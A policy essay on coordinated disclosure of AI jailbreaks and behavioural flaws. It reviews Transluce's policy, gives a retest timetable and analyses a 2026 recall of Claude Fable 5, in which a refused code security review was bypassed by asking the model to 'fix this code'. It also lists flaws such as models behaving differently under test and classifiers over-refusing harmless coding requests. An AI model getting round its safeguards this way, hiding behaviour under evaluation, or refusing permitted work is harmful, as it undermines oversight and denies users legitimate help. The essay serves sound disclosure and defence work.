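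Delay harms people differently in the two cases. The jailbreak is dangerous only if someone with bad intentions finds it, which may happen at any time or never. The harmful advice reaches users without any attacker. If it appears in one of every 10,000 conversations and the service handles a million a day, about 100 users receive it daily, and 9,000 over a 90-day notice period. Secrecy doesn't protect those users, and a warning might lead some of them to check with a doctor.

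It is uncertain whether publication would make an AI developer act faster, because the measurements concern software vendors. A report that a model gives harmful medical advice would probably worry customers and journalists, but a report of another jailbreak might not, since people have been posting jailbreaks on social media for years. The developer would find it harder to dismiss a careful report of how often a jailbreak works, and on which topics, than a screenshot.

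Software bugs and jailbreaks differ most clearly in how much work an attacker still has to do after the flaw is published. Project Zero defends publishing unpatched bugs partly by arguing that a typical report describes only one link in a chain of exploits, so an attacker still has a lot of work to do. A universal jailbreak may need no further work, so anyone who can copy the prompt could use it, including against similar models whose developers haven't heard of it. Publishing the prompt before the developer has blocked it could easily do more harm than waiting.

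Publishing the harmful-advice pattern gives a malicious person very little help, so a researcher can reasonably publish it after a short notice period or none, even though the developer may need longer to fix it than to fix the jailbreak. The researcher should still set a publication date for the jailbreak, but only for a limited account that leaves out the prompt.

### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, distinguishes between flaws in much this way in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. The policy, last updated on 27 August 2026, is meant to satisfy AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for independent third-party AI evaluations. Under requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

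Transluce defines a "security vulnerability" more narrowly than most of the security field does. It must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

- The problem is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious actors could gain meaningful help from it and cause concrete harm in the near term.
- A specific technical fix exists, and the developer can feasibly make it.

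This category includes ordinary security bugs and a small minority of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those involving offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Transluce generally tells the developer first. For publicly available systems, it generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. Transluce may also tell the developers and hosts of other systems that may have the same vulnerability.

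Most other problems count as "behavioral flaws". Transluce's examples include flattery, manipulation, hate speech, harm to users' mental health, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. These flaws carry no fixed notice period. Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing, based on three questions:

- Does a reasonable, specific and feasible fix exist, or is the flaw an unsolved scientific problem?
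- Is the developer likely to fix it during the notice period?
- Would secrecy protect the public, or would publication help people choose safer products without giving much help to malicious actors?

In the medication example, the answer to the last question is a strong reason to publish early. The answers to the first two could also support early publication. If the developer can't or won't fix the flaw soon, advance notice achieves little.

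Transluce may depart from these rules in five situations. It can withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It can hold back some attack prompts to check later whether a fix works on examples the developer hasn't seen. It can also depart from the rules if it signed a confidentiality agreement in exchange for special access, and it can remove personal information. Finally, it can give no advance notice to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This last exception gives developers a reason to offer protection, because those that do are more likely to hear about a flaw before the public does.

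Transluce classes universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but its definition of that category requires a specific, feasible fix, and developers can often only make a jailbreak less reliable. If "fix" means complete removal, many universal jailbreaks would fall outside the 60-day limit. The policy makes more sense if a substantial mitigation counts as a fix. Transluce also decides which category a flaw belongs to, so until it contacts a developer, the developer can't be sure of getting 60 days' notice.

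### A timetable for one report

Suppose the researcher reports that her universal jailbreak works in 30% of attempts on a hosted model. She sends the full prompt, the conversations and her counts. The illustrative timetable below counts all days from her report. Its 60-day limit comes from Transluce, and its time for a first reply is close to the three business days that CISA recommends to federal agencies.

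| Day | Step | What happens | Can the date be fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Acknowledgement | A member of staff replies and takes responsibility for the case | Yes |
| 10 | Reproduction | The developer says how many of its own attempts succeeded | Yes, if the report is complete |
| 14 | First mitigation | The developer blocks the reported prompt and close copies, or explains why it hasn't | Yes, for a hosted model |
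| 30 | Retest on variants | The researcher or a coordinator tries versions the developer hasn't seen | Yes for the test, no for passing it |
| 60 | Durable fix or reasoned refusal | The developer says what it has changed, what risk remains and whether it will do more | Yes for the answer, no for the fix |
| 60 | Limited publication | The researcher describes the flaw and the results without the prompt | Yes |
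| Later | Publication of the method | The researcher releases details once they are no longer dangerous | No, but a review can have a date |

The developer can promise to reply, run a test or explain a decision by a given day, because its staff control those things, but it can't promise that retraining will reduce a jailbreak's success rate to a given level by then without blocking too many harmless requests. If the analyst can't reproduce the jailbreak by day 10, she should say how many times she tried and on which version, so the two sides can compare their set-ups.

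The retest needs the most care. Suppose the researcher holds back 20 variants, and the developer has agreed to aim for a success rate below 2% on each. To be 95% confident that one variant meets that target, she needs about 150 attempts without a success. Testing all 20 would take about 3,000 attempts, so she needs automated tools and an account that the developer won't suspend.

Suppose 18 of the 20 variants never work and the other two each work in 45 of their 150 attempts. The overall success rate has fallen from 30% to 3%, but an attacker who finds either of those two variants still succeeds 30% of the time. The tester should therefore report the results for each variant as well as the average.

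She should also ask for the false-refusal rate before and after the change, because a developer in a hurry can improve its retest result by blocking almost every question about chemistry. Software vendors warned Project Zero that a harsh deadline could also distort their priorities by making them fix its reports before more serious ones.

A failed retest shouldn't restart the full 60 days. After seeing patch quality fall, the Zero Day Initiative adopted separate timelines for bugs that remain because of a faulty patch. A model developer might similarly get two more weeks to try again, with publication still going ahead on day 60.

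In the limited account, the researcher could give the success rates before and after mitigation and include the developer's reply. If the retest shows the method no longer works and other affected developers have had time to respond, she could publish the method soon afterwards. She keeps the weapons instructions private whatever the developer does.

The day-14 step cannot be applied to copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a prompt that works on them may never be safe to release. Transluce expressly allows withholding dangerous details about such models.

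The medication example would need a different schedule. The developer should still acknowledge the report and reproduce the behaviour, but the researcher could publish the pattern in the second week, while the developer is still working on a fix. The retest would use new conversations with simulated patients instead of variants of one prompt.

### How to prevent endless delay

A developer could abuse a timetable that sets no date for the durable fix by announcing every month that work was continuing. A researcher who had promised to wait for a fix would then never publish. The timetable prevents this only if the researcher can publish on day 60 without the developer's consent or a successful retest.

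A vendor's refusal to fix a flaw shouldn't extend the secrecy either. When a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix a bug, the team publishes the technical details, labels the bug "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's response. A researcher who finds a weapons jailbreak shouldn't publish the technical details, because they would be dangerous. She can still publish the vendor's refusal and the measured success rate, and give the prompt to a coordinator that can verify her claim.

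An unsolved problem can justify extending a deadline, but the extension still needs an end date. Google had extended Project Zero's deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. For Spectre and the related flaw Meltdown, the researchers published after 216 days without waiting for a general patch.

It also helps if the public knows that a deadline is running. Willis (2025) announced a Project Zero trial in which the team would publish the affected vendor and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a bug, but withhold the technical details. A researcher could do the same for a jailbreak. The notice might prompt attackers to search for it, but they already know that most models have jailbreaks, and the notice would not include how this one works.

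A limited account may still put less pressure on a developer than a published prompt that anyone can try, because the developer could dispute figures that readers cannot check. An independent retest would make the figures harder to dispute, but someone has to pay for it and the tester needs access to the model. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, it is reasonable to accept less pressure on the developer to avoid giving attackers a working method.

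Contracts create the greater risk of endless delay. A researcher who has agreed to publish only with written permission can't enforce even a reasonable 60-day deadline. The federal directive forbids agencies to impose such a condition. An AI developer could adopt the same rule by stating in its disclosure policy that researchers no longer need its permission after a set number of days.

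## The recall of Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak report

In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. The dispute was about whether the behaviour was a flaw, how serious it was, what would count as a fix and how long the developer had to make one, all of which a disclosure policy is supposed to settle.

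| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive reportedly tells US officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
| 26 June | The department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
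| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 with a new safeguard classifier |

### Who told whom

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, sells access to its models and was an early member of Project Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while testing the newly released Fable 5, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. It gives no date, and *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) says it is unclear when Amazon made contact.

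On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a White House call about another subject, according to Herrera and Nolan's unnamed sources. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

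The first-hand evidence is more limited. Anthropic confirms that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, declined to tell a congressional hearing whether Jassy had raised concerns before the order (S&P Global, 2026).

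If Amazon began testing Fable 5 at its launch, Anthropic had at most about two days' notice before the government heard about the finding, less time than CISA suggests for just acknowledging a report. Amazon did not break coordinated disclosure just by telling officials, who had their own systems to protect. But Anthropic had to answer a government demand before the two companies had agreed on what the finding meant.

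It is unclear whether any disclosure policy governed Amazon's report. Anthropic did not mention one in either of its public statements on the recall, and a private contract between the companies could have set the terms. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little reason to fear a lawsuit or a closed account, so the case offers almost no evidence about whether a safe harbour would protect an independent researcher.

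### The order and the government's reasons

One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute that evening. The first failed query was at 9:59 p.m.

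Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report republished in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it cut off everyone's access.

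Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. He cited a rule on exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, but *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that he did not identify any such use. The essay also questions whether answering a prompt "releases" a model, since the user never receives its weights or code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

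Kessler gave the department's fullest public explanation in July. He told the hearing that "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. His answer leaves open whether CAISI had examined Amazon's finding before 12 June.

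*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports two other reasons from unnamed sources, which are hard to reconcile. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If the government needed time to protect its own systems, fixing one jailbreak would not have provided it.

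The jailbreak report seems to have triggered the order, but it was probably not the only cause. The administration already distrusted Anthropic and had recently objected to the company giving Mythos to a foreign telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

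### Whether Amazon had found a flaw

Anthropic gave the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and says that Anthropic did not pay her. She describes the experiment in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches.

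Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code and check the repair. But Kahn points out that a model has to find a weakness before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses in someone else's software.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow from the start. In its 12 June statement, it wrote that the technique had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It still considered the behaviour borderline. Its classifiers block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic judged that Amazon's technique fell within that margin.

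This was a flaw under the broad definition, even if it was harmless, because Anthropic had meant to block the behaviour. Whether it justified a recall depended on what an attacker gained from it. Anthropic tested other models on Amazon's examples and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that all eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

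That comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples were easy, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do with harder code, where Fable 5 might find vulnerabilities that the other models miss. A better test would use unfamiliar software with well-hidden flaws and compare what each model found when asked to fix it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither of its statements describes such a test.

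Officials made the much stronger claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Moussouris had read the Amazon paper and described nothing like that, so her account is the better guide to what Amazon found. She may not have known what the other companies told the government, though Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak.

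Anthropic also objected to the precedent. It wrote that government recalls over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers. That would be true if the standard required models to have no jailbreaks at all, because no developer can currently promise that. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. So the standard would not have affected weaker models at first, but it would have applied to each developer whose models reached that level.

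### Whether Anthropic refused to act

A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first declined to act and dismissed the jailbreak as "not a real issue" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Another told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration had demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or remove the models.

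Both accounts may be partly right. Anthropic told officials that the jailbreak was simple, worked on other models and showed no fault in its safeguards, and someone who wanted immediate action could easily have heard that as a refusal. In software disclosure, a vendor that considers a report invalid can close it and explain why. Here, officials took the explanation as a sign that Anthropic was not serious.

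Ninety minutes was enough time to withdraw a model but hardly enough to retrain and test a classifier. A quick rule blocking the exact phrase "fix this code" would have been a poor substitute, because programmers make that request all the time.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask when the government had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria had to be met for the restrictions to end (letter reproduced in Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). With a published procedure, most of the answers would have been known in advance.

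### The new classifier

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 while keeping Fable 5 blocked, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so its earlier return suggests that the government cared at least as much about who could use the models as about how well they resisted jailbreaks.

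Anthropic had been working with the government on a safeguard classifier for Fable 5 that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he credited steps taken "in close coordination with the US government" and Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

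Anthropic says the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts, how much the wording varied or how well the classifier works against people trying to get around it.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests showed that Opus 4.8 can find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's examples and write the same exploit, so someone who repeats the experiment might still get similar answers from the older model. The block would matter more for harder code if Fable 5 can find vulnerabilities there that Opus 4.8 can't, but Anthropic's account doesn't include that comparison.

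The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive before the suspension, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so its full effect can't be judged, but even a small rise could affect many programmers because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Moussouris had warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. The additional false flags support her view that a fix would weaken the model, but they don't show by how much.

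Anthropic reports one outside check, by CAISI, whose researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This general verdict doesn't confirm the 99% figure, and it also applies to the old safeguards, which Fable 5 had when CAISI's own department restricted it. Fable 5 withstood a test by FAR.AI in July that presumably included the new classifier, but that test measured how hard the whole system was to break rather than how often one technique failed.

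### What an agreed procedure could have changed

An agreed severity scale would have made part of the dispute testable. Officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said other models had them too. If both had already agreed to judge severity by how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond what other models offer, a tester could have run Amazon's prompts on several models and had a first answer quickly, perhaps within a day.

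Amazon's examples would probably have received the lowest rating on the scale Anthropic drafted afterwards, because existing tools could do the same. But Anthropic drafted it during a dispute over its own product, so the rating would not have settled much by itself. Graders would still have had to choose whether to score the easy examples in the paper or the harder attacks the technique might allow. A low score for the easy examples would not have reassured a government that feared the harder attacks.

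A neutral coordinator might have helped more, since neither side trusted the other's experts. Moussouris was well qualified, but Anthropic had chosen her, and the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Her assessment therefore did little to persuade the administration. A coordinator that both sides had accepted beforehand could have reproduced the finding, tested rival models and sent Anthropic and the government the same results at the same time.

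CAISI had the expertise to coordinate the disclosure and already had an agreement with Anthropic to test its models before release. But it belongs to the department that issued the order, so Anthropic might reasonably have doubted its independence. CERT/CC is further from the dispute, though it is unclear whether a request to fix code counts as a vulnerability under its rules. No coordinator could have stopped Jassy from mentioning the jailbreak on a call, or removed the suspicion left by the earlier quarrels.

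With a stated timetable, Anthropic could have given a better reply than "this is minor". It could have promised to reproduce the behaviour and compare other models within days, and to deliver a classifier or explain its refusal by a fixed date. The classifier was ready in less than three weeks, well within the 60 days that Transluce allows. A timetable would also have left a record of what each side asked for and when, which is largely what the dispute is about.

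Officials were unlikely to wait 14 days, let alone 60, to act on a suspected national-security threat. The timetable would have needed an emergency stage stating what evidence justifies an immediate suspension, who decides, and whether the developer can first limit access to vetted users. Anthropic was already keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have looked for signs that someone was using the technique in an attack. The search would have been slow, because most people who asked the model to fix code were doing ordinary programming work.

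None of these arrangements would have bound the Commerce Department. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing models before release. Officials could have ignored a low severity score or a deadline that had not yet passed, although they would have had to explain why.

### Whether the recall discourages reporting

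Researchers who report a jailbreak normally expect the developer to block it. After June 2026, they might also wonder whether a report could take away a tool they and their colleagues use. There is little evidence that this deters anyone. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that some colleagues joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, while others regretted never getting to use Fable 5. This shows some social discomfort at one company, but not that anyone has withheld a finding.

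Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They were concerned that defenders would lose good tools and that American companies would stop building them, not that jailbreak reports had fallen. Pliny the Liberator was reportedly withholding a jailbreak in July, but nothing connects his decision to the recall.

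The recall could also encourage some people to report problems to the government instead of the developer. Officials acted within about a day of Jassy's call, far faster than researchers can usually expect from a company. Someone whom a developer has ignored may decide to go to the government, and a competitor may do so to get a rival's product withdrawn. In either case, the developer could lose the period of private notice that coordinated disclosure is meant to give it.

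Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. This may prevent another surprise, but a researcher who reports only to Anthropic may also be reporting to the government. The company could reduce her uncertainty by stating in its disclosure policy what it passes on, whether that includes her name, and who can see the working prompt.

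Foreign researchers have a more direct reason to worry, because under the June order Anthropic could not lawfully have given them access to Fable 5 without a licence, and a company's safe harbour cannot waive export law. The suspension also shut out American researchers, so for almost three weeks no independent researcher could use the public service to repeat Amazon's experiment. Repeating it might have shown whether the government or Anthropic had judged the experiment correctly.

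## Who could make disclosure policies mandatory for AI developers

BOD 20-01 worked because a government was instructing its own agencies. The US government has no such authority over OpenAI or Google. It could refuse to buy from companies that lack a disclosure policy, or Congress could pass a law requiring one. A regulator can endorse a code of practice that companies follow to show they obey a law. Companies can also make pledges, which nobody can enforce.

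Suppose again that a jailbreak makes a chatbot produce weapons instructions. An incident-reporting rule would require the developer to tell a regulator if somebody used the instructions and people were hurt. An audit rule would require it to show its safeguards to approved specialists. Neither would stop the developer from suing or suspending a researcher who had found the jailbreak uninvited. Protecting her would require a separate rule, and lawmakers have so far concentrated on reporting and audits.

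### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as carrying "systemic risk". Independent experts drafted a code of practice to help developers comply, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

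OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

The safety chapter contains a limited safe harbour. Under Measure 3.5, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer gives an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to its most capable released model. They also get the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The developer promises no "legal or technical retaliation" for their testing or for publishing what they find. The chapter doesn't define technical retaliation, but closing someone's account because of her tests would seem to qualify. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

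- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and delete any they come across;
- do not intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety;
- do not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

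That procedure must state that the developer can't hold up publication for more than 30 business days, about six weeks, after it learns of the findings. CISA's guidance to federal agencies allows up to 90 days. The code allows a longer delay in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Publishing a prompt that gets a model to give weapons instructions would probably meet that test. An evaluator should at least be able to publish an account without the prompt once the time limit has passed, since that probably wouldn't materially increase the risk.

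This probably does not cover the researcher with 200 prompts. She meets the code's definition of "independent external", which is having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, so she could argue that the promise extends to her. But the promise appears in a passage about people the developer grants access to, after an instruction to publish criteria for assessing applications. It is more naturally read as protecting applicants the developer has accepted.

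Anthropic's conduct is consistent with the narrower reading. It has signed the code, but it still asks researchers in its HackerOne bounty programme to stay silent until it gives written permission. The two are compatible if bounty hunters are not evaluators in the code's sense.

The chapter lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels as examples of how a developer might monitor a model after release. It also lists bug bounties as a security measure that lets the public test a developer's internet-facing systems. Neither passage includes a promise not to sue or suspend participants. The chapter's rules are stricter for invited testing of models. Before releasing a model, a developer must normally have qualified outsiders evaluate it, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody suitable.

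### What developers must report

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a law on the security of software and connected devices, has its own deadlines (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The CRA's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*).

| Event | Rule | First report due after the company learns of it |
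|---|---|---|
| Attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, or a severe security incident occurs | CRA | 24 hours, with a full notification within 72 hours |
| A model contributes to serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Code | 2 days |
| A model contributes to a serious cyber-security breach, including theft of its weights | Code | 5 days |
| A model contributes to a death | Code | 10 days |
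| A model contributes to serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Code | 15 days |

Under the CRA, the company must also send a final report within 14 days of having a fix for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident. The company files once through a shared European platform, and the national response team that receives the notification passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold.

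A researcher's private report of a jailbreak would not trigger any of these reporting deadlines, because nobody has yet used the jailbreak to cause harm. In the medication example from the discussion of deadlines, if a user died after stopping a drug on a chatbot's advice, a developer bound by the code would have ten days to report the death after learning of the model's involvement. The developer would not have had to report a researcher's warning about the same problem a month earlier.

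Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that developers avoid written records for fear of lawsuits. The code partly addresses this fear by stating that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a judge hearing a negligence claim may give little weight to a statement in a voluntary code.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers a hosted model

The CRA applies to products that a company supplies to users, such as a program they download. It usually doesn't cover software that runs on the company's own servers and that people use over the internet, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's account of guidance that the Commission published on 27 July. The guidance isn't legally binding.

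There is an important exception for remote processing that a supplied product relies on. *The new CRA guidance in practice*, by the security company Schutzwerk, lists three conditions: the data is processed at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing, and the manufacturer developed the software or was responsible for its development.

On that reading, a chatbot that people use only in a browser would normally be outside the CRA. A phone app for the same chatbot is a product, and it needs the model on the developer's servers to answer questions, so the model would seem to count as part of it. An email assistant built by another company is harder to classify, because the assistant may be a product but its maker didn't develop the model behind it. These are inferences from general rules until the Commission issues guidance on how the CRA fits with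 the AI Act, which it may do.

The rest of the CRA applies from 11 December 2027, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Manufacturers, including any AI developer whose app counts as a product, will then be legally required to have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. US agencies came under a similar duty to have a disclosure policy in 2020. But the CRA duty concerns security vulnerabilities, so a developer could comply and still reject most jailbreak reports. It also doesn't require developers to promise not to sue researchers.

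### The American state laws

By August 2026, California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut had enacted laws on the most advanced models. Disclose.io, a project that campaigns for safe harbours in security research, reviewed these four laws and six other bills in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). It found that, together, the measures require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report incidents. Some also require audits. New York's law applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so it covers only a handful of companies.

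California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report these incidents, but the law defines them mostly as events that have already killed or injured people, so an unused jailbreak found by a researcher would not qualify. SB 53 also protects employees who raise concerns about serious dangers, but not outside researchers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

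Disclose.io found that none of the ten measures creates a new offence for researchers or makes them liable. The measures also contain no safe harbour for authorised security research that uses a frontier model.

The review is about people who use models as tools. Suppose a bank hires a security tester to look for weaknesses in its network, and she asks a model to sort through the results of a scan. The bank has authorised her work, but the model may refuse to help because her request resembles an attacker's. The researcher with 200 prompts is testing the model itself, so she needs the developer's permission. A law that protected the tester would bar developers from treating authorised security work as misuse, but it would not allow anyone to jailbreak a model.

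### How state laws could affect the security tester

Some of the bills that Disclose.io reviewed describe the danger so broadly that they could seem to cover the bank's tester. Michigan's HB 4668 and an Illinois bill that has been stuck in committee since April 2025 refer to a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the system's owner agreed to it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) instead refer to a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight". That wording excludes a test that a person directs step by step, though perhaps not an automated scanner that runs unsupervised during an authorised test.

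Connecticut uses the same formula but defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", so an authorised test is not a cyberattack under its law. Disclose.io recommends this wording to other states, but notes that it only excludes such tests from the risks a developer must plan for. The wording doesn't forbid developers from blocking the tests.

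The California measures cover disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and Michigan's bill sets the casualty threshold at more than 100. No authorised test comes close to causing that much harm. Disclose.io accepts this but argues that developers will restrict any capability that could in theory lead to such an event. A developer with a documented duty to reduce cyberattack risk has one more reason to refuse an ambiguous request.

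Disclose.io presents this as an inference, and developers were refusing such requests before any of the bills existed. The clearest recent example of a developer tightening its restrictions, Anthropic's extra classifier for Fable 5, followed a federal export order. The state laws may add to the pressure, but they can't be the main cause so far.

The same reasoning applies to research on the models themselves, but the effect could either help or hinder researchers. A developer that must show it is reducing catastrophic risk might suspend suspicious accounts sooner. It might also want more reports of jailbreaks, since a safety framework that missed a publicly known one would be embarrassing to defend.

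### Pledges

Leading AI companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Almost a year later, few had kept that promise, according to a memo by Klyman and colleagues for the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few encouraged safety research or protected the people doing it. Klyman and colleagues were campaigning for a law, but their complaint matches the company policies that Longpre and colleagues had examined that spring.

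On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit. An external auditor works with the company's agreement, so the promised audit doesn't help researchers who test a model without the company's invitation.

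The 2023 pledge was closer to what outside researchers need because it covered third parties finding and reporting problems. But a company could keep it by opening a bounty for ordinary security bugs. If a pledge listed specific protections, such as no lawsuits or account suspensions for good-faith testing, outsiders could check each company's terms against it.

### Government contracts

A government can set conditions on what it buys without regulating the whole industry. Congress did something similar in the defence budget law for 2024, which told the Defense Department to develop a bug bounty for the foundation models it was building into its operations. The bounty covers only security vulnerabilities. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment that would add "unsafe model behaviors" and, where appropriate, have the department's contracts allow for participation in the bounty. The amendment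 would not require the department to use any particular model.

The directive BOD 20-01 doesn't let an agency authorise tests of the commercial model behind its chatbot. The agency could close this gap by buying only from developers whose own disclosure policies meet the directive's minimum requirements, including being open to unvetted researchers and limiting how long they must stay silent.

A government contract clause requiring a disclosure policy would bind only companies that want government business, and a developer might apply the policy only to the version it sells to the government. An outside researcher would not be a party to the contract, so if the developer suspended her anyway, she would normally have to rely on the agency to object.

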